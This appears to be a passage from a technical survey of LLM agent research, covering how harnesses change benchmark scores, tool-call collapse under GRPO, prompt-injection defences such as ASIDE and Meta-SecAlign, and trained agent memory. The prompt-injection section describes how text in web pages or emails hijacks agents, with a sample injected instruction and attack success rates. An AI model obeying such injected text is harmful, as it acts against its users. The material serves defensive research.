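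According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of two to four points that many papers report as meaningful progress in models.

If one harness were better by the same amount for every model, comparisons within a single harness would still rank the models correctly. *Harness-Bench* (2026) measures departures from this pattern. Let $y_{mh}$ be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. The interaction is

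$$y_{mh} - \bar{y}_m - \bar{y}_h + \bar{y}$$

where $\bar{y}_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses, $\bar{y}_h$ is the harness's average over all models, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall average. Applied to the basic harness and the full version of Thinker, this gives $81.9 - 65.75 - 82.25 + 70.6 = 4.5$ for Llama in Thinker. Llama therefore scored 4.5 points higher than the averages predict, and GPT-4o scored 4.5 points lower. In *Harness-Bench*, Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the averages predict. The size of an interaction depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it isn't a fixed property of the pair.

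Other recent benchmarks had similar results. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, harness and task setting. It reports that the same model can cost several times more in one harness than in another, and that spending more doesn't reliably raise the score.

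A harness can also hide real differences between models. GPT-4o led Llama by 19 points under the basic harness, but by less than one under Thinker. The state machines had taken over decisions that Llama often got wrong, and many of the remaining failures were mistakes by the simulated customer, which no agent could fix. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which all the models looked the same when the harness performed every critical step, but differed when they had to do the work themselves.

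Comparing untuned models in one harness therefore can't separate a model's weakness from a poor match between model and harness. Granite, for example, may have lost points in Roig's tests because the tool format differed from the one IBM documents. Running each model in several harnesses would show which failures persist. Trained models need the same test, because a gain that appears only in the training harness may come largely from learning that harness's conventions.

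### When training destroys the tool calls

Training a model to follow a harness's conventions can make it perform much worse. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on 300 questions from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. During training, Qwen2.5-1.5B suddenly stopped producing valid tool calls, and its score fell from 3.5% to zero. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

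The failure began when the special markers for the start of a tool call and the end of the model's turn appeared in the wrong places, such as the middle of ordinary text. Eventually the model often output only a tool-call marker followed by an end-of-turn marker. Hao and colleagues conclude that the training raised the probability of these markers too far. They show that the markers became more frequent but didn't test the cause directly, as they could have done by leaving the markers out of the updates.

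The table compares several ways of adding correct examples to the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It gives average scores on BFCL and on ACEBench, which has tools the model hadn't seen in training. The last column uses ACEBench's own format for tool calls instead of the one from training.

| Training | BFCL | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
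| GRPO alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with some correct solutions among the attempts | 1.5% | 23.2% | 25.8% |
| GRPO with hints during the attempts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written critiques of the model's attempts | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

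The methods that alternated between GRPO and SFT did best on BFCL. Their SFT stage trains the model on correct solutions to questions it failed on every attempt, because it learns nothing from those questions with GRPO alone. Alternating also worked for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 23.3%, or 19.5% with the critiques. When SFT was done first, that model still collapsed, only later, and its final score was zero.

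After GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero on ACEBench in the training format but almost as high as before in the new one. It had therefore kept most of its original ability, and a harness with a different format could still use it. After SFT, by contrast, the model did well in the training format and failed completely in the new one.

None of the trained versions beat the starting model on ACEBench in either format. All the gains were on the benchmark that supplied the training questions, and the two best methods cut the score in the new format by more than half. Ordinary GRPO improved the larger Qwen3-8B on BFCL in the *Fission-GRPO* experiment, so a collapse isn't inevitable. But a developer who trains a small model on a few hundred examples in one format may get an agent that fails when the format changes.

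## Changing the network: marking data as data, and alternatives to standard attention

The format of a prompt also marks which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool, but models sometimes treat tool text as if it were the user's instructions. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page may email a file to a stranger because a sentence on the page says to. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Changing the network so that it represents outside text differently from instructions helps, but training an unmodified network on examples of injected text has helped more so far.

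### Why a standard network has no marker for data

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers, in a table. The table has one entry per token, so the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. The network has to determine from the surrounding text whether the word is part of an instruction or part of the material it should process.

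Developers usually put special tokens around each part of the prompt to help with this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out two weaknesses. Only a few tokens carry the information, so the signal may fade over a long document, and outside text can imitate the special tokens. Their alternative is to mark every token. The software labels each one as system instruction, user instruction, data or model output, and the network adds a learned vector for that label:

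$$e_m = E^{\text{token}}[x_m] + E^{\text{segment}}[h_m]$$

where $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its label. If embeddings have 4,096 numbers, four labels add 16,384 parameters, a tiny number for a model with billions.

### A quarter turn

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark data with a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. Instructions keep their normal embeddings, and the network rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. With only two numbers per embedding, the operation would be

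$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1)$$

If "delete" is $(3, 1)$ in an instruction, it becomes $(-1, 3)$ in data. The two vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles because $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. The network splits a real embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair this way.

The rotation preserves the relations among data tokens. If "remove" is $(2, 1)$, its dot product with "delete", a rough measure of similarity, is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. After rotation the vectors are $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and their dot product is still 7. This may be why a pretrained network can learn to process rotated text with fairly little fine-tuning. ASIDE adds no parameters. Because the software assigns the labels, text in an email or web page cannot change its own label.

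### The same fine-tuning for three networks

Zverev and colleagues started from six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that had no official instruction training. The two Qwen models already answered instructions well, so their pretraining probably included similar material. They fine-tuned each model in three versions: unmodified, with segment embeddings, and with ASIDE. All three versions learned from the same 51,800 ordinary examples, none containing an injection. The unmodified version also had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data, so it was a fair baseline.

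The main test places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. The separation score is the share of cases in which the model ignores the instruction in the data, counting only cases in which it follows the same instruction when placed among the instructions. The table shows four of the models. Its last column shows results from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

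| Model | Separation, unmodified | Separation, segment embeddings | Separation, ASIDE | Instructions carried out, unmodified → ASIDE | Answers preferred, unmodified → ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% → 39.1% | 80.3% → 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% → 61.9% | 81.3% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% → 72.6% | 85.3% → 83.9% |
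| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% → 66.3% | 76.3% → 76.1% |

The other two models improved at separation but carried out fewer instructions. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44 points, but the share of instructions it carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues call this the only exception and suspect the measure is brittle. But Llama 3.1 8B also dropped, from 70.3% to 63.0%, far more than the margin of error. The changes on AlpacaEval were small in all six models. Segment embeddings did best on that test every time, though they didn't reliably improve separation.

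ASIDE also made injections less successful, but not for every model and test. On one benchmark of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the rate dropped for all six models. On the harder version of another benchmark, StruQ, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but almost all of that improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral. The average for the other four models went from 50% to 49%. Mistral's improvement is hard to interpret because the model had also become less likely to follow instructions of any kind. On the easier version of StruQ, the three Llama models resisted the plainest injections less often with ASIDE than without it, by margins that ranged from slight to clear (Llama 3.1 8B went from 78.4% to 63.9%).

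There is good evidence that the trained networks use the rotation. Zverev and colleagues took a finished ASIDE model and gave only the injected words their unrotated embeddings. The model then followed the injected words almost twice as often, with the same weights and no other change to the prompt. They also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B. With segment embeddings, the classifiers were perfect at the first layer, but in later layers they did no better than with the unmodified network. With ASIDE, the distinction remained much easier to detect in later layers.

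### From single replies to agents

All these tests involve a single reply. An agent's job is harder because its next action often has to depend on what it finds in the data. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools, one user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The agent needs to take the new amount from the notice without following any instructions the notice contains.

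*Heads of Security* (2026) gives examples of an ASIDE model failing in such settings. In one AgentDojo banking task with no injection, the model called a tool to read a file, then wrote its final response without completing the task. In another test, it misdescribed the emails it had received. A few examples can't show how common these failures are. The failures may come from fine-tuning on single replies rather than from the rotation. Giving an unmodified network the same fine-tuning and running it on the same tasks would help test this.

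### Teaching an unmodified network to ignore injections

The main alternative leaves the network alone and changes the training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data contains "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is an answer about yoga. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a response $y$, and $P_0(y)$ the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. Then $m(y) = \ln P(y) - \ln P_0(y)$ measures how much likelier the training has made that response. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, training minimises

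$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(m(y_w) - m(y_l))}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely relative to the yoga answer. An earlier method trained only on the desired response. The researchers argue that this isn't enough, because a language model has so many possible responses that making one more likely does little to discourage a particular bad one.

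In their tests on five models, hand-written injections stopped working completely, and the models seemed about as useful as before. That second finding did not hold up when much of the same team tried the method on a larger model and on agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that it had nearly destroyed Llama 3.3 70B's ability to work as an agent, then developed a version that avoided the damage:

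| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no injections | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, with injections | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| Web tasks completed (WASP), no injections | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful injections, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Successful injections, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

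The test of general knowledge didn't reveal the problem. The security scores didn't either, since an agent that does almost nothing is also very hard to hijack. SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise injections.

The damage came partly from SecAlign's training examples, which always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's request. When asked to read the landlord's notice, the model returned an empty message. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, so the model can no longer identify them by position.

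The other change was to have the starting model write both responses in each pair, one to the clean request and one to the injected instruction by itself. When trained on its own responses but with injections only at the end, the model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. When the injections' positions varied, it completed 15.5% after training on an older model's responses, 57.7% with GPT-5's and 84.5% with its own. GPT-5's responses were probably better, but less like what Llama would write. Hou and colleagues similarly found that a model learned mathematics better from solutions by an RL-trained version of itself than from those of a larger model.

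Meta-SecAlign seems to make Llama 3.3 70B a much better agent, but the improvement is peculiar to that model. Before the training, Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating calls, and the training happened to remove both problems for reasons the researchers can't explain. Three other models showed a more typical effect, each completing one or two fewer AgentDojo tasks after the training. Completion fell from 43.3% to 42.3% for Qwen3-4B, from 89.7% to 87.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 56.7% to 54.6% for Llama 4 Scout. The success rate of injections against Qwen3.6-27B fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

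This fix transfers unusually well. The training used only general requests with a single reply, yet it protected agents that call tools and browse the web. It also doesn't seem to have stopped the model from recognizing instructions in data. When the task was to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Meta-SecAlign raised Llama 3.3 70B's success from 19.8% to 78.9%. However, injections that testers adapted to the defended model still often succeeded, and Chen and colleagues say the problem isn't solved.

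### Does a marker in the network add anything to training?

ASIDE and Meta-SecAlign started from different models and used different training data, so their scores can't be compared directly. Wu and colleagues' experiment with segment embeddings comes closer to answering the question, because they varied the network and the training data separately. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on either ordinary examples or a set that included injections, with either special tokens alone or segment embeddings. The table shows how often the model resisted injections.

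| Training examples | Type of test | Special tokens only | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Injection at the end of the data | 50.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary | Injection at the beginning and the end | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With injections | Injection at the end of the data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With injections | Injection at the beginning and the end | 82.9% | 90.3% |

Changing the training data helped far more than changing the network. It added 49 points on the first test and 32 on the second, while segment embeddings, the network change, added 16 and 10. After training on injections, segment embeddings still added about seven points on the less familiar test.

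The advantage with ordinary examples may be fragile. When Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on similar data and ran nearly the same test, segment embeddings raised resistance only from 54.7% to 55.8%. A more informative experiment would combine ASIDE with training like Meta-SecAlign's and test the result on agent tasks, since ASIDE separated instructions from data more consistently than segment embeddings did.

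Zverev and colleagues see the lack of built-in separation between instructions and data as the root cause of successful injections. Meta-SecAlign's results suggest that an ordinary network can learn most of the distinction from special tokens, well enough for standard tests. It is less clear whether training alone could ever protect a model from an attacker who studies it. Both approaches rely on the software to label the text correctly. Neither can help much if the user says "do what my boss's email asks", because then the agent has to decide which instructions in the data to follow.

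### Networks that replace standard attention

Other changes to the network affect how it uses earlier text. In standard attention, the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it can look up an exact detail anywhere in its context, but this takes more computation as the text gets longer. RWKV, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet instead keep a state of fixed size and update it with every token. Many recent models combine both kinds of layer.

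It isn't obvious which design would suit agents. A fixed-size state lets the network process long histories with less computation, but it can't keep everything, so the network might lose an order number from fifty turns ago. That would matter less if the agent had memory outside the network. Losing detail might even help if it weakened the influence of old errors.

Qwen3-Next, a hybrid that combines Gated DeltaNet with standard attention, outperformed larger standard models on the single-turn version of the running-sum task. This is some evidence for hybrids, but Sinha and colleagues say only that it hints at an effect of architecture. The model also had its own pretraining and post-training, either of which could explain the result.

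The test also leaves out most of what an agent does. The model gets all the words at once, calls no tools and never has to continue from its own earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues found that how many turns a model lasts can depend heavily on how much work each turn involves, so a model that does well in one long reply may not do well over many short ones.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The models in this study simulate an agent's environment by predicting what a tool or website would return after each action, so that developers can train agents without building the real environment. Deshpande fine-tuned several models to do this and compared their predictions with real responses from three sets of environments outside the training data. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is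 1.

| Model | Type of network | Overlap in words | Longest shared sequence | Similarity of overall distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7B | Fixed-size state | 0.334 | 0.496 | 0.651 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Hybrid of Mamba and attention | 0.541 | 0.661 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard transformer | 0.636 | 0.682 | 0.873 |
| SDAR-8B | Transformer that fills in masked tokens | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.902 |

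Both alternatives to standard attention, RWKV and Falcon, did worse than Qwen3-8B, and RWKV did much worse. But the three models were pretrained differently, and fine-tuning them on the same data doesn't remove that difference. RWKV and Falcon may also have been tuned less thoroughly. Deshpande reports the best of three training configurations for them, but searched over four learning rates and four batch sizes for the main models.

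The scores are also weak evidence of how well these networks would choose actions, because they measure resemblance between texts. A simulated response of 50 words with one wrong order number would still have a word overlap of 0.98, but an agent that used that number could cancel someone else's order. A model could also imitate a website's wording poorly and still be good at deciding which button to press.

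SDAR-8B allows a better-controlled comparison because its developers converted it from Qwen3-8B. It starts a block of text with masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, using the tokens on both sides, rather than writing strictly from left to right. It clearly beat Qwen3-8B as a simulator, but the change in attention may not be the reason. WeDLM-8B, another conversion of Qwen3-8B, also fills in masked tokens but keeps the rule that each token can use only what comes before it in the input. WeDLM-8B beat Qwen3-8B on 11 of 12 measures, although extra pretraining may account for some of that.

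Deshpande also trained agents inside the simulated environments. In all nine combinations of agent and task, agents trained with SDAR-8B as the simulator did better than those trained with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, by an average of 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the simulator's design can matter for training. The agents had the same networks in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of network makes a better agent.

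The poor results of IBM's Granite, which relies mostly on Mamba-2, don't settle the question either, because Granite differed from the models it was compared with in too many other ways. A fair test would train two networks of the same size from scratch on the same data, give them the same agent training, and count how often each failure occurs. Men and colleagues' crafting game would be a good starting point because a very small model can learn it, so the test would take little compute. But its episodes would need to be much longer to show whether a fixed-size state loses details that an agent needs.

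## Training an agent to manage its own memory

A network with a fixed-size state discards details as it reads, and agents built on ordinary transformers also lose track of information when their history gets too long. One remedy is to train the model to keep short notes and work from those instead of the full history. On questions about very long documents, the accuracy of an untuned model that kept such notes fell from 62% to 22% as the documents grew, while that of a model trained to keep them stayed above 75%. Part of that gap comes from the trained model's practice at answering the questions, and even a trained model sometimes leaves a detail out of its notes and needs it later.

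### Longer windows, summaries and trained memory

The simplest way to handle a long history is a longer context window, but a model can't always use everything that fits. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B with a million-token window on RULER-HQA, a benchmark that mixes the paragraphs needed to answer a question with irrelevant Wikipedia entries. The model answered 60% of questions correctly with 7,000 tokens of text, 38% with 224,000, and none with 896,000.

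A harness can instead have a model summarise the history when the window fills up, as Codex does. A summary that omits a file path or a failed command can ruin the work that follows, even if the agent is good at coding. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B.

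Developers can also train a separate summariser without training the agent. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one to preserve the information needed to reconstruct hidden parts of a history. The summariser cut the estimated cost of running agents by about 75% on software tasks and 78% on search tasks, while scores fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained memory goes further because the agent itself learns what to write down.

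### How MemAgent reads a document

MemAgent uses the same short procedure for a document of any length:

1. The software divides the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the question, its current memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and the next chunk.
3. It writes a new memory, which replaces the old one, and the software discards the chunk.
4. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the memory alone.

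The memory is ordinary text, so the network needs no changes. Each call fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens, and total computation grows in proportion to the document's length.

Training uses a variant of GRPO in which the model processes each document 16 times. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, and every memory written during an attempt gets the same advantage. Nobody tells the model what a good memory contains, but if a memory omits a crucial name, the final answer is usually wrong, and training makes that memory less likely.

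The training documents had about 30,000 tokens at first and up to 60,000 later, so each required roughly 6 to 12 memory updates. The longest test documents had 3.5 million tokens and required about 700 updates. The trained 14B model's accuracy fell only from 80% at 7,000 tokens to 76% at 896,000 and 71% at 3.5 million.

Retrieval, a much simpler method, came close on this benchmark. Untuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 78%, 74% and 65% at the same three lengths when given the eight Wikipedia entries that best matched the question. On LongBench-QA, a set of shorter but denser documents, MemAgent averaged 51.0 and the best retrieval setting averaged 47.3. The paper mistakenly gives the retrieval average as 39.4 because it divides the sum of five scores by six. For the 7B model, the gap remains large after correction, with 48.2 for MemAgent and 36.7 for retrieval.

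### The same memory without the training

To find out what training adds, we need to compare a trained model with an untuned one that uses the same memory format. Yu and colleagues report that an untuned model with this format did better than one reading the whole text, but its performance still fell substantially on longer documents. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (Li, Yeh and Li, 2026) gives figures for untuned Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmark. The last column of the table adds the trained 14B model from Yu and colleagues.

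| Document length in tokens | Untuned, whole text | Untuned, one memory | Untuned, four-part memory | Trained, one memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 68.8% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 80.5% |
| 112,000 | 46.9% | 42.2% | 50.3% | 81.3% |
| 448,000 | 10.9% | 33.3% | 48.7% | 79.7% |
| 896,000 | 3.9% | 21.6% | 49.7% | 75.8% |

At 896,000 tokens, the memory format alone adds 18 points and training adds another 54. But the trained model is already 18 points ahead at 7,000 tokens, where it updates its memory only about twice. It had practised on thousands of questions of the same kind, which probably explains most of that lead. The other 36 of the 54 points are better evidence that it learned to manage its memory. The comparison isn't exact, because the untuned model's single memory could hold four times as many tokens.

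The untuned model's main problem was losing information it had already found. It wrote the correct answer into its memory at some point about as often in long documents as in short ones, but at 896,000 tokens, fewer than 30% of those answers were still there at the end. A small risk of loss at each update is enough to cause this. With chunks of 5,000 tokens, a fact from the middle of the document goes through about 90 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1.5% chance of losing it, the fact survives $0.985^{90} \approx 26\%$ of the time.

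The four-part memory reduces how often each fact is rewritten, without any training. At each step, the model sees all four parts but can change only the one updated least recently. A fact from the middle of the document then goes through about 22 rewrites. The same calculation gives a survival rate of about 72%, and Li, Yeh and Li measured 74%. This change to the harness added 28 points on the longest documents, about half as much as training did.

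### Details that seem useless at the time

Even the trained model loses facts. One question was about the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. By the time the model read that Tata Consultancy Services was based in Mumbai, its memory was full of other companies' headquarters. It added Tata at the end of the list, where the length limit cut off the entry before the city. Much later, it read that Warrier had worked for Tata. It then took the location from another company's entry and confidently gave a wrong answer instead of reporting that the information was missing.

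Better use of space would not have helped with another question, about the younger brother of a television episode's guest star. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's older brother about 70 chunks before it reached the text naming Doyle-Murray as the guest star. Nothing had yet shown that the family connection mattered, so the model left it out of its memory and couldn't go back to the earlier text. An agent that works with files or a search engine can look again, though this takes extra steps.

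MemAgent is also given the question before it starts reading. An assistant that has to remember a conversation for unknown future questions has a harder job. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) finds that systems that rewrite conversations into memories can keep or omit the same fact depending only on how the software divides the conversation into sessions.

### A search agent that forgets its searches

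In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a search agent on two questions at a time. At each turn, the agent writes a short passage that combines its reasoning with what it needs to remember, followed by a search query or an answer. After the next turn, the software deletes the old passage and search results. The researchers tested the agent on up to 16 questions at once. The table gives the average number of correct answers, and the largest number of tokens in the prompt and response at any point in the 16-question test.

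| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Untuned 7B, MEM1's memory format | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| MEM1, 7B | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 |
| Untuned 14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

The memory format alone saved many tokens but barely improved the answers, except on the 16-question test. Most of the improvement in answers came from training. But MEM1 was already far ahead with two questions, when there was little to remember, so much of its advantage may come from training in searching and answering. MEM1 also started as a 7B base model, while the untuned 7B agent had general post-training.

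The paper's main claim is that MEM1 performs 3.5 times as well as the 14B model on 16 questions. That ratio comes mostly from a sharp fall in the larger model's score, since MEM1 answered hardly more questions correctly out of 16 than out of eight. The scoring may have contributed to the fall, because a response scored zero if the number of answers differed from the number of questions, even by one. The limit of 20 turns also allowed little more than one search per question, so MEM1 had few turns left to search again if it forgot a result.

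### Does a short memory teach more than the full history?

MEM1's tests don't compare it with a model that had the same training but kept its full history. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on mathematics problems revealed bit by bit, much like the sharded requests of Laban and colleagues. Each turn repeats the question and adds one piece of information. The model rewrites a memory of up to 256 tokens after each piece, then answers from the question and the memory. As in MemAgent, only the final answer earns a reward.

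The models trained with a memory beat those trained on the full history by 15 to 36 percentage points, even when both were tested with the full history. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to compress information makes reasoning more robust. Alternatively, their full-history training may have worked unusually badly. RLSTA, which also trained on full conversations, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sharded mathematics from 64% to 86%. The models and tests were different, so this result can't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that training on the full history can work well.

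The researchers also gave untuned models the same memory format. Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on that benchmark from 37.0% to 87.7%. Its accuracy on the harder MATH500, which was not part of the training, rose from 26.0% to 63.8%. Some of this gain may have little to do with memory. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per response, and when the researchers halved that limit, the untuned version's MATH500 score fell to 5.0%. The untuned version had probably often run out of space at the original limit before finishing its reasoning, so training may have taught the model to be brief.

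Adding four irrelevant passages between turns also lowered the trained model's MATH500 score, to 43.8%, though a version trained with such passages scored 57.0%. If the memory omits a number from the problem, the model can't recover it from the question, so the user would have to repeat it.

### Which summary deserves the credit?

A reward on the final result gives little information about any one summary. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, and therefore proposes a separate signal that evaluates each summary directly. *InfoMem* (2026) reports that training with GRPO on the final reward alone improved results on three long-context benchmarks but lowered the score on a fourth, a retrieval test, below the starting model's. Adding a reward based on how informative the memory was about the correct answer prevented this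 drop.

*CompactionRL* relies on the final reward but adjusts it for distance. When a coding agent has about 10,000 tokens of space left, it summarises its history and continues with the summary and the last two turns. This splits an attempt into segments. If each segment received the final reward at its own end, an early summary would seem much closer to the result than it was. The training therefore multiplies the advantage of each token by

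$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants that control how quickly credit fades with distance.

Training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 50.5% to 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 13.5% to 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with the same model using untrained summaries. The training covered both coding and summarising, so these figures don't show how much the summaries improved. The untrained agent gained almost as much on SWE-bench Verified, reaching 55.5%, when it used summaries written by Qwen3.5-27B. Li, Hou and colleagues report that the method was also used to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters.

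### Tasks too long for the window

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained KLong, a 106-billion-parameter agent, to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take over 12 hours. KLong learns to continue working after part of its history is gone, but it doesn't learn to write a memory.

The researchers collected thousands of long trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and split them into overlapping pieces that fit in the model's context window. Each piece began with the task and the part in which the agent reads the paper, followed by a later stretch of work. They trained the model to imitate the actions in each piece, then used reinforcement learning in stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours per attempt. The software split these attempts in the same way, and a language model graded the resulting code.

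| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| General supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split trajectories | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

On PaperBench, a 20-paper benchmark scored from 0 to 100, KLong beat the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 51.3, but not its own teacher, which scored 69.8. Most of the gain came from imitation, which also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the running time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. The agent may therefore have improved mainly because it stopped giving up early. No test measured whether it had become better at coping with lost history. The later stages of reinforcement learning combine longer time limits with more training, so either could explain their gains.

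The benefit of reinforcement learning on other tasks was small. The number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a hard set of terminal tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security benchmark. Chance could explain each difference. Keeping the paper in the prompt keeps the instructions available, but not the result of an experiment from several hours earlier. Unless the agent saved that result in a file, it may have to run the experiment again.

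### Updating the weights during a task

An agent can also store information about its current task in its weights. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes test-time training as making small, temporary changes to a model while it is in use. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies test-time training to agents that repeat themselves in long tasks. Every five steps, the software trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to predict the agent's latest response, the latest observation, or a summary of progress in the current attempt. The adapter resets when the task ends.

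This can make a stuck agent worse by training it on its own repetitions. The method therefore gives each token a weight in the training loss:

$$w_j = \max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f_j}\right)$$

The count $f_j$ is the number of times the most frequent three-token sequence containing token $j$ appeared in earlier updates. New text has a weight of 1, and text that has appeared three times has a weight of 0.25.

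In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without the updates, it picked up one bar, failed to pick up the second, put the first back, and spent the remaining steps picking up and putting down soap. With the updates, it carried the bars to the bin one at a time and finished in 14 steps.

Across all 140 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 50.7% to 55.7% after training on its own responses. Updates without the special weights reached 53.1%, too close to 55.7% to show that the weights helped here. On SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. The gains were small for models that almost always failed and for those that rarely got stuck, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly preserves abilities the model already has.

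Reading the progress summaries in its prompt gave the agent a success rate of 49.3%, while training on the same kind of summaries gave 54.3%. The training updates made a run take 1.9 times as long, even with separate processors. They also make omissions harder to find, because a developer can read a written memory and see that a file path is missing, but can't easily check whether an adapter has stored it.
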